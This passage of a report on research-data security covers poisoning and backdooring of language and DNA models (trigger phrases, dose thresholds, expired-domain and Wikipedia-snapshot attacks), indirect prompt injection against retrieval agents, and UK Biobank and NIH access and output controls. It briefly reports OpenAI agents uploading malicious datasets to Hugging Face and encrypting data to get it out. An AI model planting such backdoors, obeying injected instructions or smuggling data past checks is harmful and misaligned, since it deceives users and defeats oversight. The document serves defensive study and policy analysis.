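One poisoning attack affects datasets that are distributed as a list of web addresses. The maintainer checks each page when adding it to the list, but users download the page months or years later. If the domain name expires in the meantime, anyone can buy it and put different content at the same address. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker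 could have poisoned.

They also simulated an attack on their own copy of the dataset. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made an image-recognition model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

As a defence, the maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each file, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file that matches it. The user's software discards any download that does not match its published hash. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing hashes, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool.

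Rejecting web images that don't match their original hashes also discards many harmless ones, because websites often resize or re-encode pictures. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who enforced the hashes would have lost most of the available images. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes the check.

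Hashes suit scientific files better than images, because files such as tables of blood tests don't need to be resized. Platforms that host their own files, as PhysioNet does, also avoid the problem of expired addresses. But hashes, like PhysioNet's checksums, cannot detect a record that was already false when the platform received it. *Can Open Be Too Open?* adds that users can check the hashes of an open model's published training data but cannot confirm that its weights came from those data, because repeating the training does not produce identical weights.

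The second weakness affects datasets that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers revert much of the vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. Carlini and colleagues showed that the snapshot schedule was predictable, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, leaving volunteers too little time to revert the change. They estimated from past edits that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, but acknowledged that account bans and limits on editing would keep the real figure lower.

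Versioned snapshots preserve false edits, so keeping them does not solve this problem. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying pages in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors make corrections. They calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

A scientific database could delay its releases too, but a slightly wrong measurement is much harder to spot than vandalism. Koilakos and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting poisoned data in healthcare AI could take 6 to 12 months. Once someone finds the problem, versioning helps developers work out which models were trained on the affected release.

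### Why 250 documents can be enough

Earlier studies of poisoned language models generally assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this was true. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

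The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text for the smaller models and ran every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

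With 250 poisoned documents in their training text, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise produced normal text, but the attack failed with 100. The backdoor worked about equally well across model sizes, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

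Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful questions only when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't teach the model what should follow the trigger and hardly dilutes the poison. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

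A set of 250 poisoned records would make up 0.025% of a repository of a million records and 0.00025% of a repository of a hundred million. This makes random inspection impractical for screening large collections. Even if reviewers recognised every poisoned record on sight, they would have to read about 12,000 records from the smaller repository to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and about 1.2 million from the larger.

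Other attacks may need a different number of documents than 250, though. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, far more than a typical row of laboratory results. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues caution that more complex ones might need more data. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, and the earlier studies they cite on whether backdoors survive are inconclusive.

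The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, whereas an attacker would first have to get them past the developer's filters. Hundreds of words of gibberish would be fairly easy to filter out, though a false but well-written medical article would be harder to catch.

### Medical misinformation and checks against known facts

In the 2025 *Nature Medicine* experiment mentioned earlier, Alber and colleagues tested that kind of poison by replacing 0.001% of the training text with misinformation. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while the model's scores on standard benchmarks did not change. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or about 600 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, attributes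 the weakness to developers' reliance on unverified web text.

The 4.8% increase is modest and came from prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. The benchmark result is more worrying. A broad medical exam may contain few questions on the poisoned subjects, so a hospital that chose a model by its exam scores could unknowingly pick the poisoned one.

Alber and colleagues therefore checked the model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. At those rates, it would wrongly flag about 21 harmless passages for every 100 harmful ones in the output. Harmful answers are probably rarer in everyday use than in such a test, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged passages.

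This defence doesn't require anyone to find the poisoned documents. It works less well for research, because a new discovery may be missing from the graph, just as a falsehood would be. Attackers can also target the graph itself, because developers often build these graphs from medical papers. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigate whether an attacker could corrupt such a graph with text written by a language model. If the graph and the training data come from the same literature, one fake paper could get into both, and the falsehood would then pass the check. A graph that experts compile by hand is safer but takes longer to update.

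### Poisoned DNA models

Nobody can tell by reading a stretch of DNA that someone has altered it, whereas a doctor can recognise a false medical claim. To test whether attackers could exploit this, Koilakos and colleagues trained two DNA models from scratch, a small version of Evo 2 with 100 million weights and GENERator with 800 million.

For each poisoned example, the researchers took a stretch of real DNA, inserted a short trigger and overwrote the next 1,000 to 2,000 letters with a fixed sequence, usually a long run of the letter A. They tried three triggers on each model: the TATA box, a motif found near the start of many genes; a binding site for CTCF, a protein that helps organise DNA inside the cell; and a sequence that appeared nowhere in the training data.

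When a prompt ended with a backdoor's trigger, the poisoned model continued with the attacker's sequence. Poisoning did not worsen its predictions for ordinary DNA. The backdoors had no detectable effect until about 0.35% of the training examples were poisoned. By about 1%, five of the six combinations of model and trigger worked more than 90% of the time.

The TATA box never worked in GENERator, which reads DNA in blocks of six letters. The trigger ended in the block ATATAT, the third most common in the training data. Koilakos and colleagues explain the failure with a ratio:

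ρ = N_adv / N_nat

N_adv is the number of poisoned examples, and N_nat is the number of times the trigger's last block occurs in the training data. For the TATA box, there were about 27,000 poisoned examples and 31 million ordinary occurrences, so ρ was about 0.0009. It was about 0.004 for the two triggers that worked in GENERator. This supports the explanation of the 250-document result that clean data dilutes the poison when it contains the trigger or the part of it that the model relies on. It also helps defenders a little, because they can rule out triggers that end in very common blocks.

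Whether an attacker could do this through a public archive depends on whether poisoning a DNA model takes a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the training data. Koilakos and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data separately, so either is possible. The small Evo 2 model was trained on 2.88 million stretches of DNA, and 1% of that is about 29,000. These would fit into about 60 bacterial genomes of four million letters each, which a determined contributor could conceivably deposit. But if the share is what matters, poisoning 1% of the 8.8 trillion letters used to train the full Evo 2 would take about 22,000 such genomes.

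The set-up also favoured the attacker because most of the poison came late in training, with little clean data after it to weaken its effect. Koilakos and colleagues accept that more poison might be needed if it were spread evenly. Software could easily screen out a run of 1,000 As. A repeating 20-letter sequence also worked and would be harder to catch with simple filters, but the researchers did not try a subtle change, such as a gene with one plausible mutation. They therefore showed that a DNA model can learn a backdoor, but did not show that a dangerous one would get through screening.

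Poisoning a model during fine-tuning takes far fewer examples. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 on 50,000 stretches of DNA around variants from ClinVar, a public archive that doctors consult when interpreting genetic tests. The trigger worked 11.8% of the time with 860 poisoned stretches and 76% of the time with 1,720.

Backdoors usually require the attacker to get the trigger into the user's input, but CTCF sites occur naturally. At these doses, natural sequences resembling the trigger rarely set off the backdoor. When the researchers poisoned all 17,196 stretches that overlapped CTCF sites, those natural sequences set it off 32% of the time.

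In a further experiment, Koilakos and colleagues changed only the labels used to train a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene in which some variants greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. When they reversed every label in one region of the gene, the AUC there fell from 0.849 to 0.415, meaning that the classifier ranked a harmful variant below a harmless one more often than above it. In another important region, the AUC fell only to 0.791.

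To get that result, the researchers had to reverse almost half of all the labels in the dataset. When they reversed 10% of the labels in the region, about 174 variants, the AUC fell only to 0.826. Label poisoning on a scale that might escape notice therefore did little damage. A laboratory can also guard against it by comparing a sample of labels with the original experiments.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites these experiments and recommends verified records of data origins, version-controlled training sets, screening and tests for backdoors. Georgakopoulos-Soares is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent endorsement. A tester who does not know the trigger cannot try every possibility, since there are about 275 billion DNA sequences of 19 letters, the length of the CTCF trigger. A near match can sometimes reveal a backdoor, however. In the small Evo 2 model,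 the CTCF backdoor still worked 40% of the time with one letter of the trigger changed.

### Planted documents and hidden instructions

A poisoned document can also mislead a model that never trained on it. When an assistant looks up material to answer a question, the poisoned document only has to rank near the top of the results. One copy may be enough, and it can take effect as soon as the platform adds it to the search index.

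*Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* lists fake citations and corrupted databases among the likely results of data poisoning. Its literature survey found almost no standard, science-specific tests for poisoning or backdoors. This leaves little basis for estimating how often a scientific assistant would treat a planted document as reliable.

Besides false facts, a file can contain hidden instructions, like those described earlier that make an AI agent reveal private material. This is called indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the retrieved text together, and may follow a command in the text as if the user had written it. For example, a dataset's description could include a command to ignore unfavourable results.

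According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, this risk is often more pressing than data poisoning for systems that retrieve documents or act as agents. That seems right, because the attacker needs only one file and does not have to wait for a developer to train a new model.

Hashes and versioning do not help, since the instruction is part of the genuine file. An agent that accepts only documents from trusted sources is safer but may miss new deposits that a researcher needs. Limiting what the agent can do is more dependable. An agent that cannot open restricted records cannot leak them, and one that must ask before sending a file gives the user a chance to refuse. However, even an agent with very few permissions could write a misleading summary.

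### Known cases

Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks on two image datasets by searching for web domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in the smaller dataset, owned by a domain trader who was showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. Their search covered web images up to 2022, so it is a poor guide to scientific repositories today.

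The malicious datasets that OpenAI's agents uploaded to Hugging Face were a way to take over servers, not to corrupt anyone's model.

The other evidence comes from experiments. Neither Koilakos and colleagues nor Souly and colleagues report a real case of someone deliberately poisoning a scientific repository, and the discussion of poisoning in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites only experiments. However, none of them searched scientific archives for such a case, and users would see no sign of a well-made backdoor. Some researchers have fabricated data to get published rather than to poison AI models, but a model trained on their data would learn the same falsehoods.

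## Controls on who sees the data and what may leave

A platform can do little about a record once someone has leaked it or trained a model on it, so most platforms concentrate on who receives the data and what those people can take away. British platforms usually organise these controls under the Five Safes framework. The Office for National Statistics published the original version, which had four safes, in 2003.

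- Safe data: the platform removes or blurs details that could identify people.
- Safe projects: the research has an acceptable purpose and serves the public interest.
- Safe people: the researchers are genuine and know the rules.
- Safe settings: researchers work somewhere that prevents unauthorised access and copying.
- Safe outputs: the results that leave reveal nothing about any individual.

These are headings, not a technical standard, so two platforms can both claim to follow them and protect their data very differently.

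### One request through the Five Safes

Suppose an epidemiologist wants UK Biobank data for a study of air pollution and asthma. According to UK Biobank, its staff first check that the epidemiologist's university has a record of genuine health research and is not in a country under British, American or EU sanctions. They also check the epidemiologist's background and affiliation. The application has to describe the study, confirm that it is in the public interest and specify which tier of data it needs. An access committee and Ethox, a bioethics centre at Oxford University, review the application. The committee sends some applications on to ethics advisers or a panel of participants.

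If the committee approves the study, the university signs a standard, non-negotiable three-year contract that forbids giving the data to anyone unauthorised. The epidemiologist then takes a compulsory course and receives a login. Every year the university must confirm that everyone with access is registered and that it is following the contract, or it loses access.

UK Biobank also limits how precisely researchers can locate participants' homes. It can supply a grid square or a small census area, but it never gives both to the same project, because the overlap might be small enough to identify someone. If the pollution study needs more precise locations, UK Biobank can set up a separate project with different participant codes. Researchers there can calculate each person's pollution exposure but cannot link it to the main dataset. UK Biobank groups the results so that none is unique to one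 person, then adds them to the main dataset.

The epidemiologist analyses the data in a trusted research environment. The UK government calls these secure data environments and says they let approved users work "without the data leaving the environment". It wants them to replace the sharing of copies of NHS data.

Software that blocks file transfers cannot stop someone from photographing the screen. Genomics England's *data security* guidance therefore forbids users from taking screenshots, sharing logins or bypassing the output check. These rules depend on users' honesty, but copying a large dataset from the screen would be slow. At 50 rows per screen, a table of 500,000 participants would take 10,000 screenshots, or more if the columns did not all fit.

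When the study ends, the results go into an airlock, a holding area where a person or a program inspects them before release. A file with one row per participant should obviously not get through, but small groups are harder to judge. In its guidance on publications, UK Biobank tells researchers to suppress or round very small numbers, with a minimum of five, and to adjust the totals to match. Otherwise, if a table hides one count but shows 37 of the 40 patients in the other groups, anyone can work out that the hidden count is 3.

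Two tables can also reveal a person's data when combined, even if neither does so alone. If one gives the average blood pressure of all 212 patients at a clinic and another gives the average for the 211 aged under 90, a reader can calculate the oldest patient's reading.

*The 5 principles that keep our volunteers' data safe*, from the British health research programme Our Future Health, describes an airlock that uses both automated and manual controls. UK Biobank adopted the same five-principle framework without an airlock. It relied on the security terms in its contract to meet the "safe settings" principle, and on staff review of researchers' publications to meet "safe outputs". That review could show that a study had strayed from its approved purpose, but only after the files had left UK Biobank.

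In March 2026, before the Xianyu listings, *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) from the campaign group medConfidential complained that the platform seemed to have no output checking, which was correct. It also said that nobody independent had assessed whether the platform met the Five Safes.

### From downloads to a platform

UK Biobank says that the software behind today's secure platforms was not available when it opened to researchers in 2012. *Trust without safeguards*, a critical letter in the BMJ, argues that Britain's data services have separated access to data from the release of results for more than two decades, with independent reviewers checking what leaves. Both accounts can be true, because a secure service for a few hundred people is much easier to run than one for tens of thousands around the world. But the letter is right that downloads left individual researchers responsible for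 keeping the data confidential.

At first, UK Biobank supplied specific data to answer a specific question. In 2016 and 2017, as genetic data became available, it began approving exploratory studies and supplying much broader datasets. Applications from abroad, particularly the United States, also rose substantially. Despite these changes, UK Biobank continued to send data out in the same way.

The platform was originally built because the data were too large to download, not to prevent leaks. Whole genomes for 500,000 people take up petabytes (millions of gigabytes), so the medical charity Wellcome provided £20 million for a cloud service. It opened to all researchers in 2021, but until 2024 they could still download almost everything except the genomes.

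Even then, researchers abroad who work with medical images objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed. UK Biobank created exemptions, which about 200 institutions now hold. These typically last until the end of 2026.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, called the end of participant-level downloads the most important change, because the old system "was built on trust". Ending these downloads is a major improvement, but the Xianyu exports suggest that it works only if somebody also inspects the files users take out as results.

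### Software that decides what may leave

UK Biobank estimated that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. According to its tender notice, *“Airlock” Output Checking System* (2026), researchers had published about 5,000 papers using its data in the previous year. If each worked 1,600 hours a year, 80 staff would have about 26 hours per paper. In that time they would also have to check the charts and intermediate results that researchers export but never publish, and there may be many of these.

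UK Biobank therefore advertised a contract worth about £2 million for software that would make most of the decisions. One component would scan each file for sensitive information, using fixed rules and adjustable thresholds, and score how much the file might disclose. Another would score the researcher's credibility from their record in UK Biobank's systems. The two scores would determine whether the file was rated green (pass), red (fail) or amber (unclear). Amber files would go to a human reviewer, and the researcher's score would affect how the reviewer handled them.

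A chart of average lung function by age group would probably be green, and a table with one row per participant should be red. A table with a few small counts might be amber. If the software settled nine files in ten, eight staff could review the rest, instead of the 80 needed to review every file. UK Biobank could make the rules stricter, but then more harmless files would be amber and researchers would wait longer for results.

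Scoring the researcher is the most doubtful part of the design. It would do little to stop someone using a colleague's login, which two of the hospitals reported, unless the software noticed a sudden change in the account's activity. It could also let more honest mistakes through. *Trust without safeguards* points out that researchers are not experts in disclosure risk. A scientist with a spotless record may therefore still export a revealing table, so a good score should not count in the table's favour.

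One argument for leaving the whole decision to experts is also that a table's risk can depend on facts outside it. Suppose a table shows that all 20 participants from one village have the same disease. No count is below five, but anyone who knows that a neighbour took part can infer the neighbour's diagnosis. A trained reviewer might notice this, or might know of a published table that would expose participants when combined with the new one.

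But people make mistakes too, and UK Biobank's tender notice says that manual systems "do not provide a failsafe". Software can apply the same rule to every file and compare a new table with thousands of earlier ones, which no reviewer could do. It makes sense to let software reject the obvious leaks and leave the doubtful cases to specialists, if there are enough of them.

The software should also refuse any file it cannot read, because someone smuggling data out could encrypt it first, as one of OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

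The software's error rate is not yet known because the software is unfinished. The Oversight Committee's summary lists its introduction for early 2027, but the detailed timetable in the same report lists the decision software as ready between April and June. UK Biobank would then be ready for NHS England to assess the platform as a secure data environment by the end of 2027. UK Biobank intends to replace the whole platform in 2028, and the output check will have to work with the new one.

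### Reopening without downloads

UK Biobank plans to readmit researchers before the software is ready. Under the phased reopening that Collins announced, researchers will initially be unable to download anything. Downloads are due to resume later in 2026 with a manual check of "only limited capacity", followed by an automated check. Blocking every download removes the need for an output check, but it also prevents researchers from taking away the charts and tables they need for a paper.

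UK Biobank will restore access only to institutions that have completed their training, annual reports and data deletion. It is also adding controls on uploads from untrusted sources. An uploaded program could contain malicious code or help a user disguise participant data as results. Genomics England similarly uses its airlock for both imports and exports.

Caixin reported that in October Collins promised to contact project leaders as soon as UK Biobank had the outstanding approvals. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, describes the dataset as "reopening" and lists an update from a UK Biobank training officer. This suggests that the reopening has started or soon will, but the notice gives no date on which researchers regained access.

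### American and British rules

US rules put more weight on where researchers work and how secure their computers are. In April 2025, NIH barred institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled-access data. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The ban accompanies a Justice Department regulation meant to keep Americans' sensitive data away from foreign adversaries.

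In September 2025, NIH (2025) issued common standards for its controlled-access repositories, which previously had their own procedures. The repositories had to register immediately and adopt standard procedures for granting access from 1 November. Requirements for security, data submission and transparency took effect on 25 February 2026. A repository that cannot comply may move its data to one that complies.

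The standards apply only to NIH-supported repositories where federal employees decide who gets access, either directly or through a partner system. They do not cover repositories where only university staff approve users. They also do not cover cloud workspaces that store data temporarily, even though researchers increasingly analyze data there.

NIH (2025) proposed a broader Controlled-Access Data Policy in December. It would require NIH-funded researchers to protect 11 types of human data, including genomes, health records, protein measurements, precise locations and images of the face or head. Researchers could release such data openly only if participants explicitly consented and a review found very low risk, or if a federal law or international agreement allowed it. Data shared before the policy took effect would need a risk assessment but not necessarily new controls.

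Repositories outside the September standards would, at minimum, have to review requests in advance, verify applicants' identities, restrict sharing with countries of concern and follow a security standard such as NIST SP 800-171. This US government standard is for organisations outside the federal government that hold sensitive but unclassified information. It covers areas including user accounts, activity logs, encryption and the response to a break-in.

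A standard like this helps keep intruders out, but it does less to stop an approved user from selling the data. NIH's four conditions do not include a trusted research environment or an output check, so a repository could meet them and still let approved users download participant-level data, as UK Biobank did until 2024.

The draft is less strict about totals and averages. NIH said it might advise that genomic summary results, such as the frequency of each variant in a study, usually need no controls. The attack by Homer and colleagues shows that such figures carry some risk, but an attacker needs the target's DNA profile to carry it out. NIH's position seems reasonable for most studies, though perhaps not for a small study of a stigmatised disease. The public could comment on the draft until 18 March 2026.

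Britain issued its own guidance in July 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) applies to government-funded organisations that hold human genomes, and sets out how they should decide on applications for access, which existing rules on cybersecurity and staff apply, and what to consider when an applicant is abroad. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees health research ethics in England, welcomed it. According to the HRA's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), the guidance relies on secure data environments, limits on international access and security measures based on the Five Safes.

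NIH excludes whole countries, whereas the British guidance appears to leave more to the judgement of the organisations holding the data. A platform following the British guidance can accept a trustworthy applicant whom a national ban would reject. However, its staff have to assess whether a foreign government might force a university to hand over data, and few of them are qualified to do so.

The Genesis Mission covers far more than health data. The security requirements in its executive order, described earlier, are broader but less specific, and they leave the Department of Energy to work out the individual controls.

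### Restricting data because of what a model could learn

Privacy rules like NIH's draft protect the people whose data a platform holds. The draft does not apply to research that produces only non-human data, so a virus's genome could remain open to everyone. Some biosecurity researchers want to restrict certain pathogen data because a model trained on them might help somebody design a more dangerous virus. A 2026 proposal for "biosecurity data levels" would grade biological datasets by this hazard, much as laboratories have biosafety levels for the organisms they handle.

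For viral data that an attacker could misuse, the most important controls are those on who gets the data and why. The usual privacy controls are poorly suited to this risk. Removing names does not make a viral genome any safer, and an output check that looks for small groups of patients would not catch a summary of which mutations help a virus spread, though that summary could be as useful to an attacker as the original measurements.

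Some developers already leave hazardous data out of training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the developers of Evo 2, the DNA model discussed earlier, excluded viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers then fine-tuned the model on 110 harmful human viruses, after which it had a modest ability to identify SARS-CoV-2 variants that evade immunity. The review concludes that filtering the training data is not enough. The experiment also gives some support to restricting data at the source, because the researchers needed the viral sequences to undo the filter.

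The genomes of well-known viruses are already on computers all over the world, and no platform can recall them. Restrictions could work better for new measurements of what a virus's mutations do, because model developers cannot get these just by collecting more genomes. In deep mutational scanning, for example, scientists make many variants of a protein and test each one. They have used this method to measure how mutations in the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein help the virus escape immunity.

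The main objection is that the same data help protect people. During the pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how well new variants would spread and evade immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. A committee that took two months to approve each request could do harm in an outbreak. A system of hazard levels would therefore need a fast, secure way to give public health laboratories access.

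It is also hard to decide which data belong in the highest level. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that developers and policymakers have not agreed on which model capabilities create the greatest risk. And restricting data would not affect models that people have already downloaded. The review cites an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5% of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

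The size of the benefit is also uncertain. According to the review, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory, and the need for practical laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier. But researchers have used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable, which is enough to take the concern seriously. The case for restrictions is good for new measurements on the few viruses that could cause a pandemic, but much weaker for pathogen data in general.

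### What the controls cost research

The most visible drawback so far is the time lost while UK Biobank's platform was closed. UK Biobank said it would extend every project by six months and would not charge for storage in the meantime. The extension is shorter than the closure, and it is of limited use to a doctoral student whose funding has run out.

The closure has also delayed new data. In July, UK Biobank announced in *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) that it had paused additions to the platform and expected the next release in the first half of 2027. The pause affects researchers who have never broken a rule and delays any medical findings that depend on the new data.

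Working on a platform can help or hurt researchers at poorer institutions. DNAnexus (2022), the company that runs UK Biobank's platform, argued that shared data, tools and storage in the cloud remove economic barriers for scientists in low- and middle-income countries. A university without a large computer can analyse genomes in the cloud that it could never store itself. But the company has a commercial interest in making this argument, and researchers have to pay for computing on the platform. A group that already owns suitable computers may have to pay for work it could once do at little extra cost. Wellcome has funded computing credits, which help until they run out.

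Security standards can also favour large institutions, because a compliant computer system costs about as much to set up for one genomics project as for a hundred. A small university may therefore find it cheaper to work on a repository's own platform than to secure its own machines, if the platform has the tools its researchers need.

Restrictions could do the most harm to international use. In 2022, 77% of the users of UK Biobank's platform were outside Britain, with 41% in the United States, 12% in the Asia-Pacific region and 24% elsewhere. UK Biobank's participants had agreed that researchers anywhere in the world could use their data on equal terms. In 2019, senior figures from two of its funders attended a meeting in Beijing to encourage Chinese scientists to use UK Biobank.

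UK Biobank has so far banned particular Chinese hospitals, while NIH bans whole countries. NIH's approach is simpler to enforce, but it excludes honest scientists along with dishonest ones, and it would not stop someone in a banned country from borrowing an American colleague's login. An output check applies equally to all users and would stop most bulk copying from a platform. It would not stop an approved user from looking up one person's record on the screen and remembering it, so platform operators worried about foreign intelligence services still have reason to be careful about whom they let in.

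## Rules for models trained on restricted data

A researcher who trains a model on a secure platform will often want to export it, to publish it with a paper or give it to a hospital. The platform's output check was designed for tables and charts, but a model's weights can contain memorised records, and nobody can supervise how a copy is used after it leaves the platform. The platform therefore has to decide whether releasing the model would also release the data.

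If a model trained on restricted data counts as restricted data itself, only approved users may have it, and a tool meant to help patients can't reach most of the doctors who treat them. But exempting models could let anyone get around a dataset's restrictions by training a model on it. Clayton, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications*, discuss four datasets that NIH funded specifically for AI development. They warn that letting only models leave a repository may still not protect individuals, and that the more weights a model has, the harder it is to tell whether training data are embedded in it.

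### NIH treats the weights as data

The NIH notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) classifies generative models trained on controlled-access human genomic data, and their weights, as "data derivatives". NIH did not need a new law for this because approved users already sign an agreement not to share the data, or anything derived from them, with people not named in their access request unless NIH approves in writing.

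A university team that wants to train a DNA language model on genomes from dbGaP must first get NIH's approval for that use. The team may then share the weights with a collaborator elsewhere only if the collaborator is also an approved user. It may not post the model on Hugging Face or give it to a hospital whose doctors lack that approval. When the project closes, the team must destroy the model along with the data. It can ask NIH to renew an expiring project to keep using the model.

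The same notice contains NIH's ban, mentioned earlier, on entering controlled-access data into public AI tools. NIH reasons that the company running the tool would be an unapproved recipient. Software developers who get access under separate terms face the same ban on sharing the data.

NIH's distinction between generative and other models is easy to apply, because a team usually knows which kind it has, but it doesn't match the risk very closely. The notice does not mention models that only classify, such as one that predicts a disease from a genome. Yet Knolle and colleagues found that, for a few patients, ordinary diagnostic models revealed almost perfectly whether their records were in the training data. A small generative model that resisted every known attack would get the same treatment as one that reproduces its training data. NIH also doesn't mention the synthetic genomes that generative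 models could produce. Clayton and colleagues cite research in which attackers could infer who was in a model's training data from its synthetic health records alone.

NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, published in May 2025, describes the restrictions as a temporary pause on sharing models and on keeping them after a project ends. NIH asked how serious the leakage risk is, particularly for large collections of human genomes, and which privacy techniques or other measures would reduce it. It also promised guidance on how researchers could keep and share such models. Comments closed on 16 July 2025. In August 2026 the March notice still did not link to any such guidance, so the pause appears to have lasted well over a year.

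The delay prevents other researchers from testing a published model unless they get approval themselves, and a team that closes its project loses whatever it spent on training. Still, NIH has some reason for caution. Nemecek and colleagues recovered every canary (a sequence planted in the training data to test for memorization) from a large DNA model fine-tuned on a small dataset, though none of the DNA was human. A blanket pause is easier to defend for a model fine-tuned on data from a few hundred patients than for one in which each genome is a tiny part of the training data.

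The rule is hard to enforce because a weights file is as easy to copy as any other, and NIH has no simple way to confirm that a team has deleted every copy. Clayton and colleagues doubt that temporarily suspending a researcher's access deters misuse, and they point out that repositories often lack the staff and legal tools to monitor compliance. The two main US rules on health privacy and research ethics do not let people sue over a privacy breach, though some states have begun to allow it.

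### UK Biobank leaves the judgement to researchers

UK Biobank looks at what a model can do. According to UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, researchers own the models they train on its data and may share or license them to outsiders. Before doing so, they must determine whether it is possible for the model to do any of the following:

- retrieve participant-level data, in whole or in part
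- generate equivalent data, whether real or synthetic
- otherwise give its user something comparable to working with participant-level data.

If a trained model could reveal participants' data, UK Biobank treats sharing it as giving direct access to that data, which its contract forbids. A shared model's outputs must also follow UK Biobank's rules on small numbers. Researchers must return the weights to UK Biobank, which can then supply them to other approved researchers.

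A model that predicts heart attack risk from age, blood pressure and smoking habits would probably pass UK Biobank's rule. A model that writes artificial patient histories would fail even if it had memorised nothing, because synthetic participant-level data are on the list. The rule therefore treats generative models much as NIH's does, in that approved researchers can have them but outsiders mostly can't. The two rules differ more over predictive models and over who makes the decision.

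UK Biobank leaves it to researchers to decide whether a model is safe to release, and they usually want to release it. The guidance does not specify any tests or an acceptable level of risk. A researcher who took its word "possible" literally might never release anything, while a less careful one could try a few prompts, see no patient records and publish the weights. Even experts in heart disease may not know that a memorised record may surface only after many repeated queries.

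In its guidance, UK Biobank expects researchers to describe a model's weights in their publications. This could mean a general description, which does no harm, or the actual values, which would give the model to every reader of the paper.

In its June 2026 report on the Xianyu listings, UK Biobank's Oversight Committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could use the trained weights to make a model reproduce participant-level data, and it called for an expedited review. The Committee offered no evidence for this and did not distinguish between kinds of model. Its claim is too strong if applied to all models. Dar and colleagues found that image generators copied more than a third of their training scans, but a formula with a dozen weights is too small to store half a million people's records.

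The Committee's view is nevertheless hard to reconcile with the guidance. If there is a reasonable prospect of extraction, extraction is possible, and researchers should answer "yes" for most of their models. At the very least, UK Biobank should not let whoever built the model decide the answer.

The guidance is stricter about publicly available generative models. Researchers may not feed participant-level data into them or accidentally enable others to do so. UK Biobank gives the example of posting data on GitHub, where an AI developer might collect them. A researcher who leaves a patient table in a code folder there therefore breaks two rules, even if no developer copies it.

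### Testing a model before it leaves

A trusted research environment could make the decision itself, but its staff cannot inspect a weights file as they would a table, because they would see only millions of numbers. They have to attack the model to see what they can learn about its training data. GRAIMATTER, a British research project, published recommendations for doing this in 2022, and a free software package called SACRO-ML runs many of the tests.

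Some model files contain training records, so anyone who receives the model receives real data without having to attack it. A nearest-neighbour classifier diagnoses a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so its file has to include those patients' records. A support vector machine, another common type of classifier, also keeps some of its training records.

For other models, SACRO-ML simulates membership inference, including the likelihood-ratio attack described earlier. The platform can make this test harsher than a real attack because it has a record of exactly which data the researcher used. In the worst-case version, the simulated attacker learns from labelled examples of members and non-members, which an outsider would rarely have. It is reassuring if even this attacker does little better than guessing.

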